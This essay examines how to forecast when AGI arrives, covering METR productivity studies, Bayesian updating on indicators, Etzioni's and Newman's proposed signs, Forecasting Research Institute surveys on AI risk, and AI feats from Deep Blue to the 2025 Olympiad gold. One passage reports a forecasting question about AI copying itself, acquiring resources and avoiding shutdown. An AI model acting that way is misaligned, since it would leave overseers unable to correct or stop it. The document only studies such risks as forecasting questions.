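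To show that a sense of difficulty contains no information about timing, we would need to know how often researchers report it when a technology is near and how often when it is far away. Wright and Rutherford show only that researchers can still feel it two years or nine years before the event. It probably does fade at the very end for the people doing the work. Yudkowsky says that three months before the reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it impossible or decades away, because by then he could see how to do it. If the researchers at a leading AI company all came to think they could see the whole path to AGI, that would be worth knowing, but there might be very little time left, and outsiders might not hear about it or believe it.

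For nearly everyone else, finding AI research hard is about as likely if AGI is five years away as if it is fifty, so the experience should hardly change their forecast. It doesn't show that AGI is near, since, as Yudkowsky noted, people were also saying "fifty years" sixty years ago.

Someone can also have other reasons for a long timeline, and Constantin gave several in 2017. Progress on benchmarks seemed to come mostly from using more computing power, systems were very bad at applying what they had learned to new problems, and she thought AGI would need a more conceptual kind of reasoning than neural networks had. These are claims about AI, so other people can check them and she can drop them if they stop being true. She admitted that when people pressed her for actual dates, her answers were inconsistent.

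Someone who stops relying on felt difficulty and has nothing to replace it might spread their probability for AGI's arrival almost evenly over a long period. One person who replied to Constantin said he had once spread his nearly evenly over the next century, with 5% left for later. That gives slightly less than 1% to each year and about 9.5% to the next ten years, which is far too much to treat as zero, though it is hardly a prediction that AGI is imminent.

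### When work feels easier than it is

Researchers' sense that their work is becoming easy may be as poor a guide to when AGI will arrive as their sense that it is hard. In the best-known test of whether people can tell how much AI is helping them, run by METR, the participants did badly.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. Most of the programmers who used AI worked with Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and some of the best models available at the time.

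The table shows what people expected and what happened, and converts each figure into the time that a one-hour task would take with AI.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
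| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The programmers had recorded the times themselves, yet they finished the study believing that AI had made them faster. Their forecasts for individual tasks were fairly good, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with AI and without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and an hour and ten minutes of easier work could well feel shorter than an hour of harder work.

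The slowdown is a shaky result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, the sample was small, and the programmers knew their large, mature projects so well that AI could help them less. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The gap between belief and measurement is harder to dismiss, because even if AI slowed the programmers by only 2%, their estimate of a 20% speedup would be off by 22 percentage points.

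The follow-up suggests that the slowdown may have disappeared. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, which started in August 2025 with newer tools. For the ten programmers who returned, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new programmers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

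METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. If such tasks are common, the experiment missed the cases where AI helps most. The participants' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that the tools now help, but the programmers in the first study liked the tools too.

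People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have meanwhile grown. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the *value* of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

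People can also correctly sense that their own part of a job has sped up and still misjudge how much sooner the product will be finished. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who found that programmers with AI produced 30% more code, with no statistically significant increase in finished software. The code had to wait for other people to review it, and the average review time rose from about seven days to more than ten.

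None of these studies measured anyone's AGI timeline, but they are a reason to be suspicious if AI researchers say their jobs have become easy. That claim would need checking against how long the work takes and what it produces.

### Experts who changed their minds

In 2023 several prominent researchers shortened their timelines after seeing what language models could do. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. He told CBS in March that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. In May, after leaving Google, he predicted 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

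Hinton gave at least two reasons. One was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a milestone. The other was that GPT-4 might have a better way of learning than the brain does. He said that the largest models had perhaps a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, but that GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person.

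Hinton's reaction to PaLM's joke explanations adds less evidence than the explanations themselves. Anyone could read the explanations, so his reaction adds something only if he is better than the rest of us at working out what they imply. He understands neural networks better than almost anyone, but he has been too impressed before. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten, but hospitals are still training them ten years later.

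The argument about connections is more useful than Hinton's change of mind, because we can examine it without trusting his judgement. But it isn't conclusive. A language model is trained on thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so it may be better than a brain at storing information and much worse at learning from a small amount of text. That weakness matters a lot if AGI has to learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples.

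Still, it means more when someone who expected AGI to be far away is impressed than when an enthusiast is. Hinton had good reason to know how limited these systems had been, and he shortened his own forecast. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and Hinton had both revised their estimates from decades or even centuries to possibly a few years or decades. But they were responding to many of the same models, so their revisions are much weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

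thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI, called Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI after getting it to do original academic research and other tasks. He also called it "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities are very uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave that model and five others real tasks from her work at the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mollick had asked for the most impressive thing the model could do, but an employer also needs ordinary tasks done properly.

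## How far an event should move a forecast

Mollick's praise for Fable 5.2 and Hong's disappointment with it are both evidence about how near AGI is, but neither is conclusive. Someone who hears of both can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much to change her timeline, if at all, provided she can say how likely each event was if AGI is near and how likely it was if AGI is far away.

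### Bayes' rule

A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 40% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2045, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. She considers whether, by the end of 2027, an AI system will have held an ordinary office job for six months, learning the work as it goes and needing no more supervision than a new employee. She thinks this has an 80% chance of happening if AGI will arrive by 2030, a 50% chance if it will arrive between 2031 and 2045, and a 20% chance if it will arrive later or never.

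By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H once an event E has happened is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability she gave the hypothesis beforehand, and P(E | H) is the probability of the event if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the event's overall probability. To find it, she multiplies each prior by the event's probability under that hypothesis and adds the results: 16% + 20% + 8% = 44%. She then divides each of the three numbers by 44% to get her new forecast. If the deadline passes without the event, she does the same with the probabilities of its not happening, which are 20%, 50% and 80%.

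| AGI arrives | Prior | Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 20% | 80% | 36% | 7% |
| 2031–2045 | 40% | 50% | 45% | 36% |
| Later or never | 40% | 20% | 18% | 57% |

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with a likelihood ratio, which is the event's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here the ratio is four, because the event has an 80% chance of happening if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 20% chance if it arrives after 2045 or never. The forecaster's odds between those two hypotheses were 1 to 2 before the event. Multiplying by four makes them 2 to 1, which matches the 36% and 18% in the table.

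The likelihood ratio determines how far the odds move, but where they end up also depends on where they started. Suppose a more sceptical colleague agrees with her about how informative the event is, but began with 2% on AGI by 2030, 18% on 2031–2045 and 80% on later or never. After the event, his probabilities should be 6%, 34% and 60%. He has tripled his estimate for AGI by 2030 and still thinks it unlikely. She would be wrong to accuse him of ignoring the evidence, because he gave it the same weight she did.

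Even an astonishing event is little evidence about when AGI will arrive if it was about as likely to happen whether AGI is near or far. If the event had an 80% chance under all three hypotheses, every likelihood ratio would be one and the forecast would stay at 20%, 40% and 40%. An AI company's announcement that its latest model is its best yet comes close to this, since companies will go on releasing better models whether AGI is four years away or forty. People can overlook this when they reason that AI is now doing something we would expect to see if AGI were close. That reasoning uses the event's probability if AGI is close but leaves out its probability under the other hypotheses.

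Another easy mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If a second event has the same probabilities as the office job and is independent of it, the chance of AGI by 2030 rises again, from 36% to 52%. But suppose the second event is that another company's system, built with much the same methods, also gets through six months in an office. After the first system's success, the second is likely under all three hypotheses, so it should hardly move the forecast. Similarly, if a new model breaks records on ten similar benchmarks, those records are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

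### Signs that fail to appear

Before 2028, the forecaster doesn't know which column of the table she will end up in. She expects a 44% chance of moving to 36.4% and a 56% chance of moving to 7.1%. The average is 0.44 × 36.4% + 0.56 × 7.1%, or 20%, which is her original forecast. The other two rows also average back to their priors, as they would for any event and any set of numbers.

If seeing an event would shorten a forecaster's timeline, not seeing it has to lengthen her timeline. A sceptic who promises to worry once AI can do a particular thing should give a deadline for it, and a worried person who points to the same thing should agree to worry a little less if the deadline passes without it. A forecaster who shortens her timeline after every success but never lengthens it after a disappointment is making a mistake, even if she interprets each success correctly. If she already expects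 to forecast an earlier date next year, she should move her forecast earlier now.

An event can move a forecast more by happening than by not happening. Suppose a much more dramatic event, an AI system running a hospital on its own by the end of 2027, has a 5% chance if AGI arrives by 2030, 0.5% if AGI arrives between 2031 and 2045, and 0.1% otherwise. If it happened, the chance of AGI by 2030 would rise from 20% to 81%. If it didn't, the chance would fall to just over 19%. Many people have an event like this in mind when they say they will know AGI is near when they see it. It would convince almost anyone, but it probably won't happen by the end of 2027 even if AGI is near, so its absence is only weak evidence that AGI is further off.

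A person's current forecast limits how much she can expect to change her mind. If she gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance, she cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that takes her to 50%, because a 10% chance of reaching 50% already accounts for her whole 5%. Sceptics who say they don't expect anything in the next year or two to persuade them may therefore just be consistent.

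A sign also needs a deadline. "An AI will hold an office job" is nearly certain to come true at some point if AGI ever arrives, so without a deadline it doesn't help a forecaster judge whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2045. Time passing without AGI is also evidence, which the example has left out so far. If the forecaster had spread her 20% evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, a year without AGI would remove five points and leave her with 15 out of 95, or about 16%, before she considered anything else.

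### When nothing can come first

No indicator can exist in the case of the twenty-sided die from the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose AGI depends on one insight, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that somebody has it. Until somebody does, the expected wait is always twenty years, and the chance that the insight comes within the next five years is always 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even in the year before it arrives. Everything the forecaster sees before then is equally likely whether the insight is one year away or fifty, so all her likelihood ratios are one and watching more carefully will not help.

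If she doesn't know how many sides the die has, her expected wait grows with each roll that isn't a one. Say she thinks it equally likely to have twenty sides or a hundred, so that her expected wait is sixty years. After twenty years without a one, she should think a hundred sides more likely, and her expected wait rises to about 76 years. Her timeline is therefore longest just before the one comes up. Similarly, someone who grew steadily more sceptical through decades of broken promises about AI might have reasoned well and still be badly surprised.

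If AGI instead comes through an accumulation of insights, progress will be visible. Suppose it takes five insights, and everyone can recognise each one when it comes. The expected wait is 100 years at the start and 40 after the third. Counting insights is then a useful indicator, as long as people know that five are needed. Yudkowsky expected that nobody would know how many were left. In that case, people could still expect AGI sooner after each new insight, but they would not know how soon.

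People can also miss gradual progress by measuring the wrong thing. If a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one job in 38,000. At 99% it will finish 37% of them, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Someone who tracks only completed jobs will see years of failure and then a sudden leap, even though each improvement cut the error rate by the same factor of ten.

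Nobody has shown which of these pictures fits AI, and the truth may be a mixture. Most abilities could improve steadily while AGI still depends on one missing piece, perhaps the ability to store new long-term memories, on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero. The steady improvement would then help little in predicting when that piece will arrive.

### Four tests for an indicator

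This suggests judging a proposed indicator by whether it distinguishes near from distant AGI, whether it leaves enough lead time, whether outsiders can check it, and whether it is hard to game.

A sign's likelihood ratio measures how well it discriminates between AGI being near and AGI being far off. Signs generally become clearer the later they appear, and the most discriminating sign is AGI itself. An AI that did nine-tenths of all office work would be excellent evidence that AGI was close, but it would come too late for someone who needed ten years' notice to train safety researchers. How much notice a person needs depends on what they plan to do with it.

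An event should move a forecast less when outsiders can't check it. Suppose nobody can inspect the AI in the office, and the forecaster hears about it only from the company that built it. She thinks the company would certainly announce a success, and would also claim success half the time if the system had failed. An announcement then has a 90% chance if AGI arrives by 2030, 75% if it arrives between 2031 and 2045, and 60% otherwise. It should raise her estimate for 2030 from 20% to 25%, rather than to the 36% that the event itself would justify. The smaller increase is right even if the company is telling the truth, because she can't verify the claim.

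Gaming also makes an event weaker evidence. If developers learn that people are watching for an AI that can hold an office job, they may pick an unusually simple job and build a system around it. The event might then have a 95% chance if AGI is near, 90% in the middle period and 80% otherwise, and it would raise her probability that AGI is near from 20% to only 22%. This can happen without cheating, because any sign that brings prestige or investment will attract people who want to produce it.

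Loose wording can have the same effect. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of prose and poetry by a program called Racter. Readers were curious about it mainly because a computer had written it. Anybody whose indicator was "an AI publishes a book" would have had to declare it met then. A measure can also miss progress. Someone could track the share of freelance jobs advertised online that AI can do, but customers will stop advertising a kind of job once AI can do it, so the share might stay flat while AI improved a great deal.

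### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a list of indicators in an *MIT Technology Review* article called "How to know if AI is about to destroy civilization". He thought AGI was decades away and that worrying about it distracted people from existing problems. But he accepted that there should be warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine.

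He named four warning signs. One was AI that formulates its own learning problems, turning a vague goal into something a machine can be trained on. The others were fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as the Winograd schemas that a panellist had mentioned to Yudkowsky. He thought that if AI passed the full Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, it would already be too late for a warning.

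The list deserves some credit, since Yudkowsky's complaint was that people who wanted to wait would not say what they were waiting for. But each canary does badly on at least one of the tests. Anyone can check a Winograd score, yet a system had reached 90% on these problems before the article came out, and AGI did not follow soon after. Either the canary discriminates poorly or its lead time is very long, and we can't tell which from one case.

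Self-driving cars are harder to fake because passengers and other drivers notice crashes, although an operator can choose easy streets. It is less clear that driving needs anything like general intelligence. The adoption of self-driving cars and AI doctors also depends on regulators, insurers and public trust. A medical board might keep AI out of hospitals for years after it became better than most physicians, so the absence of AI doctors is only weak evidence that AGI is far off.

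AI that formulates its own learning problems would probably be the best evidence that AGI is near, since a machine that could do this well would be doing a large part of what AI researchers do. For the same reason, it might leave the least time before AGI. It would also probably appear first inside a company, where outsiders could not see it.

Etzioni expected ample time, once a canary collapsed, to design off switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. This is the weakest part of his argument. Miners trusted canaries because they had long experience of what happened to the bird and then to the men, but nobody has observed the interval between an AI canary and AGI. Etzioni's confidence that it will be long seems to come from his belief that AGI is decades away, so someone who doubts that belief has no reason to share his confidence.

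### Newman's two scenarios

Steve Newman, a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote two stories of AI progress for *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). He first wrote the slowest one he could defend, leaving out catastrophes and deliberate pauses. Then he wrote the fastest he could tell "with a straight face", and looked for places where the two differed. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

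Some of the differences concern reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and agents, which pursue a goal for a long time with little supervision.

| What to watch | In the fast scenario | In the slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Gains spread from maths and code to tasks with no clear right answer | Gains stay within neat problems whose answers are easy to check |
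| Agents | Consumers and businesses adopt them widely from 2026 | Pundits are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030 |
| AI research | AI produces most of the innovations, and progress accelerates | AI makes researchers who are seeking breakthroughs only twice as fast |
| Breakthroughs | At least one a year as important as reasoning models | One every few years |
| Investment | Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Companies may cut back for a while |

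The slow scenario relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process you don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI makes half of a job ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would be just twice as fast. So AI could become extremely good at self-contained problems without transforming society. When the slow scenario ends in 2035, AI has changed the economy significantly and disrupted some large companies and job markets, but the world still works in broadly the same way.

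Even Newman's fast scenario was slower than the two or three years some people expected AGI to take. He thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs, such as a way for models to keep learning from experience, and that the roughly two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3 had produced only one. He had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without a good deal of luck. If AGI was coming within a few years, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. He would take slow and unreliable progress on several of them as strong evidence that AGI was not imminent.

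Writing both scenarios is better than listing impressive feats because it forces a person to ask how likely each sign is if AGI is far away, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that people forget. Newman also said in advance what he would conclude if the signs failed to appear, and gave them dates that would leave a couple of years' warning. He also tried to allow for misleading signs. Slow adoption caused by regulation would not count against a short timeline if AI development was unaffected, but slow adoption caused by inertia might, because a truly flexible AI should fit itself into a workplace as a new employee does.

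His indicators are harder for outsiders to check. He thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, and he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could tell. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic partly support that doubt. Several of his other indicators are visible but vague. For example, reasonable people could look back at 2026 and disagree about whether businesses had adopted agents "widely".

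The indicators are also far from independent. Nine signs that each favoured the fast scenario two to one would together favour it by 512 to one if they were independent. But an advance in reasoning would probably make agents more reliable, increase their use and attract more investment, so four or five of the signs could have a single cause. Newman didn't assign any probabilities, so he avoided the mistake of combining the signs as if they were independent, but readers have to decide how much weight to give each one.

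### Measuring how informative a question is

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies that put numbers on possible signs. Both are about whether AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100, not when AGI will arrive, so their results don't rank signs that AGI is near. They are useful here for their method and for what they show about how people expect to change their minds.

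For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and which events with at least a 10% chance of happening by some earlier date would change that estimate a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of the answers. Each event branches into "happens" and "doesn't happen", and each branch has its own probability of extinction. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

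Eight superforecasters then judged the questions. To compare them, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much learning the answer should change a person's forecast on average. With U for the outcome that matters and C for the event in the question, the formula is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It is zero when the new forecast equals the old one and grows as they move apart. The formula weights each possible change of forecast by how likely the person thinks it is. Because the result is hard to interpret by itself, the researchers also express it as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the person would gain from an oracle that simply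 told her whether U will happen.

The formula also works if U is "AGI arrives by 2030". In the invented example, the AI in the office is worth about 14% of the maximum. The AI running a hospital would move the forecast much further if it happened, but it is so unlikely that it is worth only about 2%. Someone choosing what to monitor over the next year would do better to watch for the AI in the office.

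By this measure, the interview questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and governments would respond ineffectually, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best popular question, about whether researchers would succeed in making superhuman AI safe, scored 0.28%.

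A famous bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 scored almost as well as that, and it shows why popular questions tend to score low. The superforecasters and a separate group of experts put the chance of a pass at 40–50%, so the question meets the requirement that the event be reasonably likely. But they would hardly have changed their forecasts of extinction either way. People on forecasting sites choose questions because they find them interesting in themselves, and nobody claimed this one was a good guide to extinction.

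The "nine times" figure is fragile and probably makes the interviews look better than they were. The researchers tested only thirteen of the 75 questions thoroughly, and chose most of those because they had done well in an earlier round of one-minute judgements, largely by the same eight people. They chose the rival questions for popularity, so some of the advantage may come from filtering. The filter was not very good either, since it removed the question about large-scale deaths, which the researchers later put back. An average over eight people can also depend heavily on one of them. Much of the second-best question's score came from one person's strong opinion, and for every question at least one person expected to learn little or nothing from the answer.

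The study also shows that its ranking would be a poor guide to AGI dates. One of the popular questions was about when machines will match human intelligence, which is close to asking when AGI will arrive. It scored 0.14% of the maximum, but for someone trying to date AGI, the answer would be worth almost 100% of the maximum.

### What would change people's minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used the same measure to look for questions that might settle an argument. In April and May 2023 they brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, debated each other and suggested events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median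 forecast of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Sceptics and worried participants both thought AGI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by then, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how quickly, which is another reason not to treat their answers as evidence about arrival dates.

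Quite different events would change the two groups' forecasts. The sceptics' list included the development of technologies that could kill everyone, and AI deliberately swinging a democratic election. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. The worried group gave more weight to war between major powers and to whether researchers found a solution, even a theoretical one, to the problem of making AI do what people intend.

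One question that mattered to both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median worried participant gave it a 25% chance, so the worried group would also learn something from a negative answer. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

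Part of the reason is arithmetic, since a sceptic at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, and someone at 5% on AGI by 2030 can't expect to be at 50% soon. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if two sides with a large disagreement could expect a single question to resolve most of it, they would probably disagree less already. It had not asked how the questions were related, so it could not say what would happen if several surprising events occurred together. Their combined effect may matter more than any single answer, because people who are unmoved by one surprising event might be persuaded by five.

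Some much-discussed events would not have changed the forecast of the median member of either group. One was American economic growth averaging 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Another was AI writing both published review articles and several of the most popular phone apps. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and thought 4% was not especially surprising by historical standards. Someone forecasting the date of AGI could reasonably treat both events as more informative than the participants did.

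The participants' answers were also less stable than the decimal places suggest. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the first killing at least 10,000 people or costing $1 billion, and the second ten times as bad. When the worried group spent about ten minutes on it, their median forecast was 37% if the disasters occurred and 23% if they did not. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, their median forecast if the disasters occurred was 17%, below the earlier 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the lower forecast mostly to the hope that disasters would make people take the danger seriously.

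An accident could be a reason to either shorten or lengthen an AGI timeline. It might show that AI was more capable than people had thought, but also lead governments to restrict its development for years. If the restrictions have the larger effect, a forecaster who considers only what the accident reveals will shorten the timeline when they should lengthen it.

For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would change their forecasts most if superforecasters' median estimate of extinction rose to at least 5%, and the worried group would do so if leading safety researchers halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons. That is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a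 group waits for the others to react, the group can fail to respond to many warning signs.

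## Feats and benchmark scores as signs

Arguments about whether AGI is near usually start from something an AI has just done, such as winning a game or setting a record on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems). Feats like these have surprised people for decades, and AGI did not follow. Yudkowsky's explanation, in his 2017 essay, is that the first impressive things machines manage are mostly the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated.

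### The first feats to fall

Suppose researchers list five feats and guess that each needs an AI of strength 100 on an imaginary scale. The feats really need 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160, so the guess is right on average. When AI reaches 40, it achieves the first feat, and anyone who trusted the guess will think AI has reached 100. Judging by the first feat achieved causes this mistake, because that is the feat whose difficulty the researchers overestimated most.

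Later, the same selection misleads people in the other direction, because the feats AI still can't do are as skewed a sample as the ones it did first. Once AI reaches 120, the two remaining feats are the ones whose difficulty people had underestimated, so a sceptic who points to them will think AI is below 100.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an imaginary program that did something impressive in 1974. It would have succeeded because the task had some shortcut, not because AI was so good at the time. An observer can identify this kind of success only by looking at how the machine did the task.

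In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and judged them by rules that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand. Some people had expected that only a machine much closer to general intelligence could do this. Yudkowsky thought we learned something about progress in AI from the match, but mostly that a program can play superb chess with techniques that don't carry over to other problems.

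AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind had trained its neural networks to imitate human players' moves, then improved them by having the program play against itself, without anyone specifying what a good position looks like. Yudkowsky concluded that existing techniques went further towards generality than people had expected. He also lowered his opinion of the human brain, because if evolution had given people a way of learning that machines couldn't approximate with enough computing power, he would have expected it to show in Go.

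Later research supports him on generality. In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and beat a leading program at each. But all three games have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. Most work has none of these features, so AlphaZero showed only that the method was general among problems with these features.

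Yudkowsky would not say whether AlphaGo meant that AGI was within ten years. He wrote that we would need to watch a thousand Earths to learn whether a computer Go champion reliably precedes AGI by a decade. The ten years ended in March 2026, and by most definitions AGI had not arrived. One reader of the essay asked who had named Go as a late sign of AGI, since he had only heard people say that Go would take another ten years. Another replied that Go had been on his own list. Private lists like this are hard to learn from because nobody else can check what was on them.

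### Two forecasts from one panel

The conference panel that Yudkowsky questioned made two forecasts, one about Winograd schemas and one about a robot. In October 2017 he wrote that the Winograd forecast had a year left, so the panel probably met around the end of 2016.

A standard Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" switches the answer but leaves the grammar the same, so the reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases. Guessing gets half of these right, so the best systems at the time of the panel did barely better than chance.

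Within months a new method reached about 70%, but scores had hardly risen further by the end of the two years, so the forecast held. Later in 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% by further training a language model called RoBERTa on about 44,000 new problems of the same type.

The meaning of the 90% is less clear. The same model scored 79% on the new problems, from which the researchers had tried to remove giveaway patterns of wording, while people scored 94%. Some of the earlier progress therefore probably came from such clues in the original test. But RoBERTa had learned from ordinary text rather than being built to work out pronouns, and the same approach was improving scores on many other language tasks. In its method, this success was more like AlphaGo's than Deep Blue's.

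The other panellist's forecast, about a robot that puts away the dishes, has held up much better. In October 2025 Joanna Stern, a reporter for the Wall Street Journal, tried Neo, a household robot that its maker was about to sell. With a person operating it remotely, Neo took five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. Robot companies have released more impressive videos, but they choose which videos to release, so the videos do not show how often the robots fail.

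A child can do both of the panel's tasks, yet AI nearly mastered one within three years and was still far from mastering the other after almost nine. Whether the robot's failure in the kitchen is a reason to expect AGI later depends on how AGI is defined. The failure matters little if AGI only has to do intellectual work.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The panellists gave no probabilities. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, gave differing probabilities for AI success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the best school-age mathematicians try to solve six very hard problems. The question was whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it. Yudkowsky gave this at least 16%. Christiano gave it 8%, and gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

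In early 2022, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* how the result would change his beliefs. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human abilities to far greater ones, from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze would not change either estimate, because he thought those much more likely.

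Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. This implies a likelihood ratio of 2, so Christiano must have thought a gold twice as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 as if it would not. Since he gave a gold an 8% chance overall, he must have put it at 12.8% if transformative AI would arrive by then and 6.4% if it would not. By the same numbers, he should have lowered his 25% to 23.7% if 2025 had passed without a gold.

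He scored the disagreement in the same way. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if it happened, and Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit if it didn't. Christiano once suggested that after a gold, readers might give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of his own. He withdrew this as a recommendation because neither had thought carefully about the question.

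In July 2025, AI systems from two companies reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the Olympiad's own graders gave Google DeepMind's system 35 of 42 points. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, which is meant to be the hardest. So Christiano lost on the gold medal, as he confirmed when a prediction market on the question settled, but his forecast about the hardest problem seems to have held.

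The medal is better evidence because of how the system won it. A year earlier, DeepMind had reached the silver standard with two specialised systems. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then ran for two to three days. The 2025 system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and finished within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours. But Luong and Lockhart say that DeepMind had trained it further on mathematical data and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems, so it was not quite a general model taking an exam. The Olympiad checked only the answers and did not examine the system.

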